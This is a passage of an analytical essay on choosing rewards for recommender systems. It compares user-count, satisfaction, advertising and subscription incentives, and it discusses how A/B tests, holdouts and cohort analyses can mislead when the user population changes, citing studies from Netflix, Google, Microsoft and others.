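Policy B now has the highest total when $w$ is between about 0.14 and 0.42. Below that range C is best, and above it A is best. Above 0.80 every policy has a negative total, so a platform with no users would score higher than any of them. The result therefore depends on the designer's choice of zero point.

Which users' outside option the designer needs to measure also depends on the policies being compared. A and B have the same number of easy-to-please users, so those users' outside option doesn't affect the choice between them. That choice depends only on whether $w$ is below 0.42 for hard-to-please users. The choice between B and C depends mostly on easy-to-please users, because C has 1,000 more of them. If hard-to-please users have an outside option of 0.3, B beats C whenever easy-to-please users have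 one above 0.12.

The designer could estimate these values with experiments like Bursztyn and colleagues', which put a dollar value on giving up an app, but would still have to convert dollars into satisfied weeks.

A competitor can also change the outside option. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models two platforms that choose how much harmful but engaging content to show, and users then choose which one to join. Each platform is therefore part of the other's outside option. Suppose a rival of the invented platform gets worse and $w$ falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Policy B's total rises to 860 and C's to 900, so the operator would switch to C just when users are less likely to find something better elsewhere. A designer could prevent this by fixing $w$ at the value of a reasonably good alternative.

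### The marginal user

Ivan Vendrov's 2023 essay "The Tyranny of the Marginal User" argues that chasing user numbers makes consumer apps worse. Companies want even users who get little from the product, because they can show those users advertisements or because a larger network keeps competitors out. Product teams therefore try to raise daily active users. Each person adds one to that number and pays the same flat fee, often zero, so a team gains nothing by pleasing someone who would have stayed anyway.

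The total number of users rises or falls with marginal users, who are just about willing to use the app. Vendrov describes the marginal user as impatient and intolerant of any complexity. Teams simplify the app to suit these users, and loyal users lose features they valued. Loyal users are slow to leave, so the damage takes a long time to show up in the figures. Vendrov's main example is OkCupid, a dating site that moved from long profiles towards swiping. The example illustrates the pattern but doesn't establish how common it is.

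Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, studied a version of this problem in which a monopolist sets both price and quality. Prices do not reflect how much quality is worth to inframarginal consumers, who would buy anyway. To correct this, a regulator needs to know the average value of quality across all consumers, which is hard to find out.

The difference is easy to write down. Let $q$ be some feature of the service, $u$ the value a person gets from using it, $N$ the number of users, and $W$ their total benefit above their outside options. A small change in $q$ has these effects:

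$$\frac{dN}{dq}=M\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial u}{\partial q}\,\middle|\,\text{marginal users}\right], \qquad \frac{dW}{dq}=N\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial u}{\partial q}\,\middle|\,\text{all users}\right].$$

$M$ measures how many people are close to joining or leaving. Only their tastes affect the user count, while everyone's tastes affect total benefit.

Suppose 1,000 loyal users each get 8 points more benefit from a service than from their best alternative. A redesign takes 3 points from each of them and attracts 100 newcomers who gain 1 point each. The user count rises by 10%, but the total benefit falls from 8,000 to 5,100.

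Under these formulas, though, the marginal user need not be impatient. If the next 100 people would join only for more accurate recommendations, and better accuracy also gave each existing user 1 more point, the same reward would improve the service for everyone. Similarly, when the invented platform can choose only between A and B, a user-count reward favours better service for hard-to-please users, because they are the ones A drives away. Adding C reverses the result, because easy-to-please users who stay out of habit raise the count by more.

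Vendrov's argument is also stronger for an app's interface than for its recommendations, because everyone gets the same menus, while a recommender can show demanding and impatient users different videos. The two groups' interests still conflict over anything they share, such as the catalogue or a single set of ranking weights.

### Subscriptions and advertising

How an operator earns money affects which users it can afford to lose. Suppose a person who uses a service for $h$ hours a week gets a net benefit of

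$$v+bh-\tfrac{1}{2}h^2.$$

Here $v$ is the value of having the service at all, minus the value of the outside option, and $b$ is how much the person initially values using it. Each further hour is worth less, so the person uses the service for $b$ hours and gets $v+b^2/2$ in total, which is also the most they would pay.

A hypothetical service has 100 devoted users with $v=9.5$ and $b=1$, and 150 heavy users with $v=0$ and $b=4$. A redesign makes the service more gripping but less distinctive, which raises $b$ to 5 for heavy users and lowers $v$ to −1 for devoted users, who leave.

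| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 250 | 150 |
| Hours of use per week | 700 | 750 |
| Highest subscription revenue, in dollars | 2,000 | 1,875 |
| Total net benefit, before any fee | 2,200 | 1,875 |

An operator that earns one dollar in advertising per hour of use would choose the redesign. An operator that charges a subscription would keep the original, because it could charge 250 people 8 dollars each. Rewarding the number of users would also favor the original, so in this case the harm comes from paying the operator per hour of use.

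The result depends on the assumption that devoted users and heavy users are different people. If the devoted users also spent four hours a week on the service, losing them would cut use from 1,000 hours to 750, and even an operator paid by advertisers would want to keep them. The assumption is probably more realistic for a reference site that experts consult briefly than for a music service whose most devoted users listen all day.

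Subscriptions do not remove the marginal-user problem either. If the redesign attracted another 120 heavy users, it would increase user numbers, hours and subscription revenue, even though the devoted users would still have lost a service they liked.

### Users who attract other users

Rewarding the total number of users gives every user equal weight, but people join a service partly because of who else uses it. In *Multidimensional Platform Design*, Veiga, Weyl and White (2017) argue that a platform needs the right users as well as enough of them. Their examples include Facebook, which opened first to Harvard students, then to other elite universities, and later to everyone.

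Their formula for the value of attracting a certain kind of user adds these indirect effects to the direct one:

$$\lambda=(I-\Sigma)^{-1}v_{\text{direct}}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how strongly each useful characteristic of the user base attracts people who also have useful characteristics, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With one characteristic, the formula becomes $v_{\text{direct}}/(1-\sigma)$. If a user is worth 1 directly and attracts others worth 0.5, who attract others worth 0.25, and so on, the total is 2.

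This can strengthen the case for serving hard-to-please users. If they write the most careful reviews or make the videos that others come to watch, losing them harms the platform far more than losing the same number of typical users. But the formula measures value to the platform, including how much advertisers would pay to reach someone, so an operator could also use it to justify neglecting people who buy little. And as Bursztyn and colleagues' campus experiment showed, users can draw one another in through social pressure as well as enjoyment.

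### Weighted sums

No single term so far is safe to maximise alone, so designers combine several. The usual method is a weighted sum with fixed weights, which *MORL-A2C* (2026), a study of healthier food recommendations, describes as the main practical option for large catalogues. Adding user numbers, in thousands, to average satisfaction gives

$$R=\bar s+\beta\,\frac{N}{1000}.$$

The reward favours Policy A when $\beta$ is below about 0.24 and Policy C when $\beta$ is above that. It never favours Policy B, because B beats A only when $\beta$ is above 0.27 and beats C only when $\beta$ is below 0.23.

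B is still a reasonable compromise, with more users than A and higher average satisfaction than C. It belongs to the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy beats on every measure. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* that weighted sums can reach every point on the front if it is convex (bulges outwards). Here the front bends slightly inwards at B. On a straight line between A and C, the point with the same number of users as B has an average satisfaction of 0.72, just above B's 0.71.

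A nonlinear formula can rank B highest. For example, multiplying average satisfaction by the square root of the number of users gives 26.4 for A, 26.7 for B and 23.0 for C. But a designer who didn't already prefer B would have no particular reason to choose a square root.

*Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) proposes learning a varied set of policies and letting a person choose among them, so nobody has to express their preferences as weights beforehand. *MORL-A2C* points out that learning the whole Pareto front usually requires too much computation for a large catalogue. A team could still compare a few policies this way, and would at least see B before rejecting it.

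### Minimum standards for each group

Designers can also set limits on what a recommender may sacrifice. They might maximise the number of users subject to a minimum level of satisfaction $c_k$ for each type:

$$\max_\pi N(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_k(\pi)\ge c_k\ \text{for every }k.$$

On the invented platform, a minimum of 40% for both types rules out A and C and leaves only B. Any minimum above 30% and up to 50% has the same effect. At 25%, C would also qualify, and it would be chosen because it has more users than B. At 55%, none of the three would qualify.

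In training, the designer can enforce a minimum by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each percentage point by which a group falls short. With a minimum of 50%, C falls 20 points short for hard-to-please users. B scores higher than C only if the penalty exceeds 55 users per point. Many training methods adjust the penalty automatically, raising it while a group is below the minimum.

Requiring equal treatment would be a poor substitute for a minimum. The gap in satisfaction between the two types is 65 percentage points under A, 30 under B and 20 under C. A rule that minimised the gap would choose C, which serves both types worse than B does. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* gives an example from lending, in which a rule meant to treat groups equally leads to more loans for less qualified people in one group. More of the group's borrowers then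 fail to repay, which lowers its credit scores and leaves it worse off.

A minimum standard also requires the operator to know which group each user belongs to. If the operator measures only current users, it can meet the standard for hard-to-please users by losing the hardest to please among them. Tracking a fixed cohort of new users avoids this. Without group labels, the operator could use Hashimoto and colleagues' robust training, which sets an upper bound on every group's loss. The bound is most informative when losses differ much more between groups than within them. If each group contains a few very dissatisfied people, the bound will be too high to guarantee much.

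### Learning the weights from a long-term measure

A user count is hard to use in a ranking formula because no single video affects it predictably. Jeunen and colleagues, who worked at the Indian social media company ShareChat, kept the usual weighted sum of predicted reactions but learned its weights. They trained the weights, written $a$, to raise a "North Star", the long-term measure the company cares about most, such as retention or growth.

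To collect data, the team gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights for three weeks. They could then estimate how a new way of choosing weights, $\pi_\theta$, would perform without running it:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_j)}{\pi_0(a_j)}\,r_j.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the random policy that produced the data and $r_j$ is the outcome for user $j$. The fraction gives more influence to users whose weights the new policy would choose more often. Suppose half of users got a low weight on shares and 70% of them returned, while the other half got a high weight and 72% returned. A policy that used the high weight 80% of the time would have an estimated return rate of 71.6%.

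The estimate becomes unreliable when the new policy differs greatly from the random one, because a few users then dominate it. A learner that simply maximised $\hat V$ would tend to pick weights that looked good by chance. Jeunen and colleagues therefore maximise a cautious lower bound:

$$\hat V-1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\tilde n}},\qquad \tilde n=1+\frac{n(E-1)}{E}.$$

$\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the variance, and $E$ is the effective sample size, roughly the number of users who substantially affect the estimate. With $n=1{,}000$, the adjusted sample size $\tilde n$ is 991 if $E$ is 100, 501 if $E$ is 2, and 1 if $E$ is 1. In simulations, the best version of this correction gave reliable intervals with up to 60 times less data on average.

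How the team randomises the weights also matters. If it draws each of eight weights evenly from a range, each has an 80% chance of falling in the middle 80% of its range, but all eight do so only 17% of the time. Most users therefore get at least one rather extreme weight. Jeunen and colleagues recommend a bell-shaped distribution, which keeps more of the data close to the weights already in use.

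Even with all this, "retained users" was too noisy to learn from. The interval for the new policy's effect included increases of up to 300%, which no ranking change could plausibly achieve. The team replaced "retained users" with a learned reward, a combination of metrics that they had fitted to past A/B tests to detect changes in the North Star as reliably as possible. They then tested the resulting weights on two short-video platforms for two weeks each.

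| Measure | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Next-day retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learned reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

These are 95% intervals for the change. The learned reward rose on both platforms, as intended, but retention clearly rose only on Platform B, where the team had learned separate weights for each feed. On Platform A, the number of heavy users also rose. Like other proxies, the learned reward can rise without a clear rise in the outcome it stands for.

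A larger limitation of the method is that someone has to choose the North Star. If they chose user growth on the invented platform, better learning would only find weights that led to Policy C sooner.

The operator could set a minimum standard for the satisfaction of hard-to-please users and estimate it from the same randomised data. But these users make up only 7% of current users under Policy A. If their answers varied as much as everyone else's, the interval around their average would be about 3.7 times as wide as the interval for all users, so a cautious learner would have trouble confirming that any new weights met the standard.

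## Experiments when the user population is changing

Operators usually decide whether to launch a new reward by running an A/B test. The test splits current users at random, so the two groups start out alike, but both consist of people who stayed under the old policy. If the new policy would eventually retain a different mix of people, a short test measures its effect on the wrong population. *Evaluating for the long term* cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most tests lasted two weeks or less.

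Ma, of the review site Yelp, showed that an algorithm can pass such a test and still permanently reduce both the number of users and the average quality of their recommendations.

### A model with arrivals and departures

In Ma's model, one unit of new users arrives in each period. A unit could stand for a million people. The recommender sees one trait of each user, which determines the quality $q$ of that user's recommendations, a number between 0 and 1 such as a click or completion rate. It cannot see a second trait, $e$, which stands for staying power and depends on things like personality and work. At the end of each period, a user leaves for good with probability

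$$(1-q)(1-e).$$

In the main example, half of newcomers belong to a well-served group with a quality of 0.75, and half belong to a poorly served group with a quality of 0.25. Within each group, half have high staying power and half have low. As on the invented platform, the steady-state number of users is arrivals divided by the departure probability.

| Group | Staying power | Arrivals per period | Chance of leaving | Steady-state users |
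|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well served | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/16 | 4.00 |
| Well served | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3/16 | 1.33 |
| Poorly served | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3/16 | 1.33 |
| Poorly served | 0.25 | 0.25 | 9/16 | 0.44 |

The service has 7.11 units of users, three-quarters of them well served, and an average quality of 0.625.

A developer tests an algorithm that raises quality for the poorly served group from 0.25 to 0.4375 and lowers it for the well-served group from 0.75 to 0.703. Over one period, average quality rises to 0.637 and the share of users who leave falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. Both results favour the new algorithm, so the developer launches it.

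| Periods after launch | Users | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 7.11 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 7.11 | 0.637 |
| 1 | 7.14 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 7.15 | 0.629 |
| 5 | 7.13 | 0.623 |
| 7 | 7.11 | 0.620 |
| Long run | 6.86 | 0.611 |

The number of users grows for two periods and drops just below its old level in the seventh. The poorly served group eventually grows by a third, from 1.78 to 2.37, and most of that growth comes early because its members come and go quickly. The well-served group shrinks by 16%, from 5.33 to 4.49. This loss is larger than the other group's gain but happens more slowly, because well-served users stay a long time even under the new algorithm.

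Ma finds that both test results can mislead only when the proportional gain for the poorly served group is more than nine times the proportional loss for the well-served group. In the example, the gain is 75% and the loss is 6.25%, a ratio of twelve.

It is debatable whether the new algorithm is worse for people. The two groups join in equal numbers, so average quality weighted by arrivals rises from 0.50 to 0.57. Ma calls the change harmful because the service ends up with fewer users, but an operator who cared most about serving each newcomer well could reasonably keep the new algorithm.

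### Why quality and user numbers agree in the long run

In the steady state of this model, average quality and the number of users always move together. For each type $k$, arrivals equal departures:

$$a_k = N_k(1-q_k)(1-e_k).$$

Dividing by $1-e_k$ and adding up the types gives

$$\sum_k N_k(1-q_k) = \sum_k \frac{a_k}{1-e_k} = K.$$

The left-hand side is the total number of users $N$ multiplied by one minus their average quality $\bar q$, so

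$$\bar q = 1-\frac{K}{N}.$$

The constant $K$ depends only on who arrives, so no algorithm can change it. It is the number of users the service would have if quality were zero for everyone. In the example, half of arrivals have $1-e = 0.25$ and half have 0.75, so $K = 0.5/0.25 + 0.5/0.75 = 8/3$. The formula gives an average quality of 0.625 with 7.11 users and 0.611 with 6.86.

In this model, an operator can't raise long-run average quality by losing dissatisfied users. An operator can do so on the invented platform, where Policy A has both the highest average satisfaction and the fewest users. The models differ because Ma's formula makes every user respond to quality the same way. For example, raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.75 halves any user's chance of leaving, whatever their staying power.

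Average quality can rise while the number of users falls if groups respond differently to quality. Suppose 10 loyal and 10 demanding people join a service each week. Loyal users leave at a rate of 10% a week whatever they see, while demanding users leave with weekly probability $(1-q)/2$ at quality $q$. If quality is 0.6 for everyone, the service settles at 100 loyal and 50 demanding users. A new algorithm raises quality to 0.9 for loyal users and lowers it to 0.5 for demanding ones. The number of demanding users eventually falls to 40, so the service has 140 users instead of 150, but average quality rises from 0.60 to 0.79. An operator who tracked only average quality would not detect the loss of users by running the test longer, because the average stays higher.

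Ma lists several other limits. The model is idealised, and so much else changes in real data that the effect is hard to isolate. It applies to services that people can freely join and leave and that are mature, since a fast-growing service has no meaningful steady state. A company that maximises revenue may accept losing unprofitable users. Many recommenders change so often that they may never reach a steady state. Ma suggests looking for evidence at companies where layoffs or reorganisations left a recommender with minimal maintenance, so that its user base could drift towards a steady state.

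### Counting everyone the test assigned

One remedy is to include everyone originally assigned to each policy in the calculation, even those who have left. Suppose the invented platform is in its steady state under Policy B and tests Policy A on half of its users. The fifth-week results for users who were present at the start are as follows.

| Measure | Policy B | Policy A |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, as a share of users still present | 73% | 83% |
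| Satisfied, as a share of everyone assigned | 58% | 52% |

The first measure favours A because most of its hard-to-please users have gone. The second treats them as unsatisfied and favours B.

The Netflix tests that Zhang and colleagues analysed used this kind of average, taking the mean of a daily figure over all members assigned to a version. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a similar approach to departures in an online experiment on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching service. The experiment tracked users who had been active before the test and counted them as lost if they were never active during it.

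The method suits quantities that are zero for someone who is absent, such as visits or satisfied weeks. *How to Measure Your App* (2020), which uses Snapchat as its example, notes that analysts can enter zero for a missing user's engagement but not for a performance measure such as the delay in creating an image. Survey scores have the same problem, because entering zero for someone who has left would invent a rating they never gave.

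An operator must also fix the list of users before the test begins. Many tests assign people only when they visit, which over-represents frequent visitors. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half the days. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, two-thirds of them daily visitors. If a service has many people who hardly ever visit, each doubling of the test's length only halves this bias.

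The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, use that regularity to correct the estimate. If $h(k)$ is the effect measured over $k$ days, the corrected effect is

$$k\,h(k)-(k-1)\,h(k-1).$$

In simulated 14-day tests with a true effect of 0.333, the correction cut the average error from 0.022 to about 0.002. It assumes that the change being tested does not affect how often people visit. A reward for retention is meant to affect how often they visit, so the correction is a poor fit for testing one.

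### Following groups by arrival date

Existing users also react to a change partly because it is new. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that Netflix therefore prefers to test on new members, who have no earlier version to compare with. But there are fewer new members, and at the time each had a free month, so Netflix could not measure their retention accurately until a month after the last one joined. Its tests typically ran for two to six months.

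Testing an algorithm on new users does not always reveal a loss of users sooner. The departure rates in Ma's example show how long different comparisons would take to show the new algorithm doing worse.

| What the operator compares | First period in which the new algorithm is behind |
|---|---|
| Existing users who are still present | 3 |
| Average quality for current users | 4 |
| All current users, with equal numbers joining each version | 7 |
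| Newcomers from a single period who are still present | 9 |

Half of newcomers belong to the poorly served group, compared with a quarter of existing users, so the early gain is larger among newcomers and hides the later loss for longer. If a period were a week, an operator who tested only newcomers and stopped after two months could still approve the algorithm.

Comparing people by how long they have used a new version can also show whether they are changing their behaviour. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a method Google developed to find out whether people learn to ignore advertisements on its search pages after seeing many poor ones. A long A/B test cannot easily answer this, because seasons and changes to the system also affect the difference between its two groups, often by more than any learning does.

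The researchers compare groups that are seeing the same version. In the simplest design, one group sees version A for several months while another sees B, and then both see the same version. Any remaining difference between the groups comes from what they experienced earlier. This design produces no result until the end, so the researchers added a second one. Each day, they draw a fresh random sample from a large pool of people who normally see A, and show that sample B for the day. They compare the sample with people who have seen B all along. If long-exposed people click on 2.7% of advertisements and the fresh sample clicks on 3.0%, long exposure to B has reduced clicking by a tenth.

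After each of ten changes to Google's advertising system, users' willingness to click moved gradually to a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) attribute these shifts to the quality of the advertisements users had previously seen or clicked. Google used the results to cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business, although short tests can make showing more advertisements look more profitable.

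The method can give misleading results when people leave. Google tracked cookies, small files that identify a browser, and measured learning for whole groups, not for individuals. If the people most annoyed by version B stop searching, the remaining group clicks more on average even though nobody has learned anything. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) warns of this survivorship bias and of unstable cookies in long tests at Microsoft. Hohnhold and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely to explain their results, because the quality of the advertisements reliably predicted the changes and other checks came out as expected. Their defence is fair for a search engine that people seldom abandon over advertisements, but weaker for an entertainment app.

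Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, add departures to this approach. Their example is a streaming service that inserts advertisements between streams. They estimate the change in the total value an average user will bring in before leaving:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left[m_T(t)\,S_T(t)-m_C(t)\,S_C(t)\right].$$

Here $m_T(t)$ is the number of clicks per active user after $t$ days with the new version, $S_T(t)$ is the share of users still active, and $m_C(t)$ and $S_C(t)$ are the same quantities for the old version. People enter the test on different dates, so several groups provide an estimate for each length of exposure. The method averages these estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

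The Huawei researchers tried this on 14 days of clicks from 41,768 users, adding an artificial boost that faded and an artificial rise in departures. In the first week, the gain in clicks was 0.32. The estimated long-run effect per active user was close to zero, at 0.02, while the estimated change in total value was −0.70. An operator who looked only at active users would have approved the advertisements or considered them harmless. Because the researchers added the departures themselves, the experiment shows that the method can detect such a loss, but not how common such losses are. They also measured value to the business, and a user who clicks on more advertisements is not necessarily better served.

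### Long-running holdouts

A holdout, or holdback, is a group of users who keep the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. It gives slow effects time to appear.

Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer of the terms that demote low-quality content. According to *Evaluating for the long term*, after a month these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the reverse when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the holdout group.

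The workshop's participants consider such reversals rare, and suspect that published work overstates them because they make interesting stories. They expect reversals mainly in particular cases, including changes to signals of content quality. Microsoft reported that it could find no test in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. This suggests that mistakes like the one in Ma's example are uncommon. But teams tend to stop tests with very large effects early, and few teams run long ones, so there is least evidence about the cases where a reversal would matter most.

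The size of an effect on retention can change a lot over time, even when its direction stays the same. The participants said that on social media, a ranking change takes around a month to reach half of its long-term effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test captures little more than a quarter of it.

Holdouts can also measure the combined effect of many changes. Over 60 days in early 2025, Netflix froze the recommender for a control group and gave the other group every improvement it launched. Aridor, Chou and colleagues analysed the results for 8.56 million subscribers in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). Members who received the improvements watched 0.37% more hours, tried 1.2% more titles and played something on 0.21% more days than the control group. These effects held steady or grew over the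 two months.

Aridor and colleagues also encountered a composition effect, but among plays instead of users. Members finished more titles and gave more positive ratings, but the share of plays that earned a positive rating fell slightly. Better recommendations may have led people to try extra titles that they liked less than their first choices. The researchers tried to correct for this but could not tell whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse matches. They report viewing and ratings but not cancellations, so their results do not show whether two months of improvements kept more members.

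*Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a two-month holdout in which one group used a recommender without its two filters for outdated items. The filters reduced the rate of item dismissals by 0.16% and raised positive engagement by 0.26% (margin of error 0.18 points).

A combined holdout can help detect a problem that Ma raises. A developer might keep launching changes that each bring a short-term gain and a long-term loss, so that every new gain hides the losses from earlier changes. Each change would pass its own test, but a group that had received none of them would eventually do better. The holdout measures only the total effect, so the operator still has to work out which changes caused it.

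Holdouts must also include newcomers, because a closed group of users only shrinks, whichever version it gets, and never reaches a steady state. If the operator assigns equal numbers of newcomers to each version, it can compare the number of active users in the two groups directly. The groups can still take a long time to reach a steady state, especially at a service with monthly billing like Netflix. Kuaishou's test of its return-time reward ran much longer than most, but Ma doubts that even this was necessarily long enough to reach a new steady state.

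### Reporting by user type and extrapolating

Ma asks whether experimenters should divide users into segments but leaves the question open. In the model, segmenting users solves the problem. In the one-period test, the departure rate rises from 9.4% to 11.1% in the well-served group and falls from 28.1% to 21.1% in the poorly served one. Each group has 0.5 arrivals per period. Dividing arrivals by the new departure rates gives 4.49 and 2.37 units of users, or 6.86 in total. The operator therefore has the correct long-run figure after a single period, when the overall departure rate has fallen and wrongly suggests that the user population will grow.

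The calculation works because the new algorithm changes departures in the same proportion for people with high and low staying power, so the hidden mix within each group ends up unchanged. On a real service, an algorithm might mainly drive out people with low staying power, and the early departure rate would then overstate the eventual loss. Arrivals might change too. Even so, dividing arrivals by the departure rate for each type is easy, and a large gap between the result and the current number of users would give an operator reason not to trust the test's averages.

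Other methods extrapolate from the early trend. Simionato and colleagues fit exponential curves to each version's clicks and to the share of users who stay, then extend the curves beyond the end of the test. This is reasonable when an effect moves steadily in one direction, but in Ma's example the number of users rises and then falls. An exponential curve through the first three counts (7.11, 7.14 and 7.15) levels off at about 7.16, but the true long-run figure is 6.86. Fitting a separate curve to each group would be much more accurate.

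Forecasts based on past tests don't require choosing a curve, but their accuracy depends on how closely the new test resembles the old ones. Participants in the workshop behind *Evaluating for the long term* warned against applying a forecast learned from notification tests to a ranking test. One gave the example of a team that finds that day-7 engagement predicts day-60 engagement well, then sends users a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement would rise, but it would no longer predict day-60 engagement as it did before.

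Netflix's experience is still encouraging. Zhang and colleagues found no past test in which relying on a forecast from two weeks of data would have led Netflix to launch a change that was significantly harmful after two months. Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the improvements that the forecasts missed. The researchers consider this worthwhile, since two-week tests could allow up to four times as many experiments. But the benchmark was the average over the first 63 days, which may fall well short of a steady state. Pandora, a music service, found that the effects of changing the amount of advertising could more than double between two months and a year.

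### When users influence one another

All of these comparisons assume that one person's experience does not depend on which version other people get. Wang and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for search engines and operating systems, but not for social media.

Suppose a new feed directly causes an extra 2% of users to leave, and each departure causes an average of 0.5 more among that person's friends. After a full launch, the total loss is 2% + 1% + 0.5% + ..., or 4%. In an A/B test, the friends of people who leave are spread across both groups, so these further departures occur at about the same rate in each. The test therefore shows a difference of 2%, half the loss from a full launch. Running the test longer or counting departures more carefully would not correct this.

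Word of mouth causes a similar error in estimates of how many users join. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain that a Netflix member who enjoys better recommendations may persuade friends to join, but those friends are not part of the test. Netflix tried to estimate this effect by comparing countries that had received a change with countries that had not. It concluded that a change that keeps more members may attract a comparable number of new ones, in which case an ordinary test would miss about half of the growth. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt call these estimates "quite unreliable".

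People also affect one another through the data used to train the recommender. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) observes that a new model usually serves a small test group while learning from data that the old system shaped. Tests therefore often underestimate how well the new model would perform after a full launch. The underestimate could be especially large for a policy designed for hard-to-please users. If the old policy has driven most of them away, the new one has few examples to learn from during the test and would get more only after keeping such users for a while.

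On a two-sided service, the operator must also choose which side to randomise. The Wantedly Visit experiment assigned recruiters to one of two recommendation methods but measured departures among job seekers. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* acknowledges that a job seeker could encounter recruiters from both groups, which would tend to make the two methods look more alike than they are.

An operator can reduce these errors by assigning each country or community to a single version, so that most people who influence one another get the same one. This makes the estimates less precise, because detecting a small change in retention takes millions of separately assigned users, and a service has at most a couple of hundred countries to assign. Countries also differ in many other ways. Assigning communities gives more units to compare, but friendships and word of mouth cross their borders,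 so the experiment would still miss some of the influence.

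## Testing whether the reward serves content quality

A well-run experiment can establish how many users stay under a given reward, but not whether they get good recommendations. To determine that, an operator has to measure quality, which can be defined in several ways.

"Quality" can mean the user's judgement in the moment, recorded by a "like" or a survey straight after a video; the user's judgement on reflection, such as the next day; or an independent standard such as accuracy or craft. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) use the word only in the last sense in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They define a quality metric as a score for an item that does not depend on who is viewing it and that clearly marks the item as better or worse. Paid raters, trained classifiers or fixed rules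 can supply the score.

These meanings of quality often conflict. A viewer who believes a gripping documentary about a miracle cure may be pleased with it both at the time and the next day, even though it is false. Someone may enjoy watching two strangers quarrel but regret it by the evening. A careful lecture may be excellent but far too advanced for the person who gets it.

### Why the check must differ from the reward

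However a designer defines quality, the measured reward $R$ will equal true quality $Q$ plus some error $E$. Training raises $R$, but the increase can come from either $Q$ or $E$, and $R$ alone does not show which one rose. A second measure helps only if its errors have different causes from those of $E$.

*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from Meta. The system it describes includes a model that judges whether a post matches the preferences a user has expressed. The model was right on 98.85% of test examples, but other language models had labelled those examples, as well as the first round of training examples. On 1,029 examples that people had labelled separately, it was right 95.8% of the time. But the published error rates imply that only about one in twelve of these examples carried the rarer label, so a model that always gave the common label would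 have scored about 91.5%. Meta's model found three-quarters of the rarer cases.

### Dissatisfaction that clicks do not record

In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied people who open a recommendation, spend time on it and then realise they did not want it. The researchers call the initial uncertainty "hesitation" and any unwanted engagement that follows "tolerance". Both look like interest in a click log, because someone who opens ten products and buys three has the same click record as someone who opens ten and leaves annoyed.

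They ran two surveys through a Chinese website for software developers, with 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the first, 94% of respondents said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59% said they felt frustrated, annoyed or as if they had wasted their time when something they had looked at for a while turned out not to interest them. 70% said they would eventually stop using the platform if this kept happening. That 70% probably overestimates how many would leave, because the respondents were current users predicting their own behaviour and the questions described the bad experience rather pointedly.

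The researchers then looked for signs of tolerance in other data. On the shopping site Taobao, they counted clicks that didn't lead to a purchase, a saved item or an addition to the basket. On Kuaishou, they counted videos where the user watched a smaller share than their own average. On both services, people with more of these events were more likely to be less active the following week. This correlation would also appear if people were losing interest in shopping for other reasons.

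A live test on a Chinese video platform provides better evidence. Before the test, the platform's ranking model was trained to treat every click as a success. In two groups of 80,000 users, the researchers relabelled clicks followed by unusually short viewing as failures. In two more groups, they still counted these clicks as successes but gave them less weight, depending on how far the viewing time fell below the user's norm. Each test lasted seven days.

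| Group | Label for shallow views | Next-day retention | Time on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| 2 | Failure | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| 3 | Weak success | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| 4 | Weak success | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The daily retention figures behind these averages range from −1.82% to +2.70%. The 28 figures average about +0.5%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4 points if the days are independent. They are not fully independent, because the same users appear on multiple days, so the gain is likely but not certain.

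Zou and colleagues interpret higher retention with less viewing as a sign that the recommender wasted less of people's time. They may be right, but they did not ask the users in the live test. Their definition of "tolerance" also guarantees that even a delighted user will have many tolerance events, because some viewings always fall below a person's own average. Behaviour can suggest where users are dissatisfied, but confirming it requires asking them.

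### Item surveys and the people who do not answer

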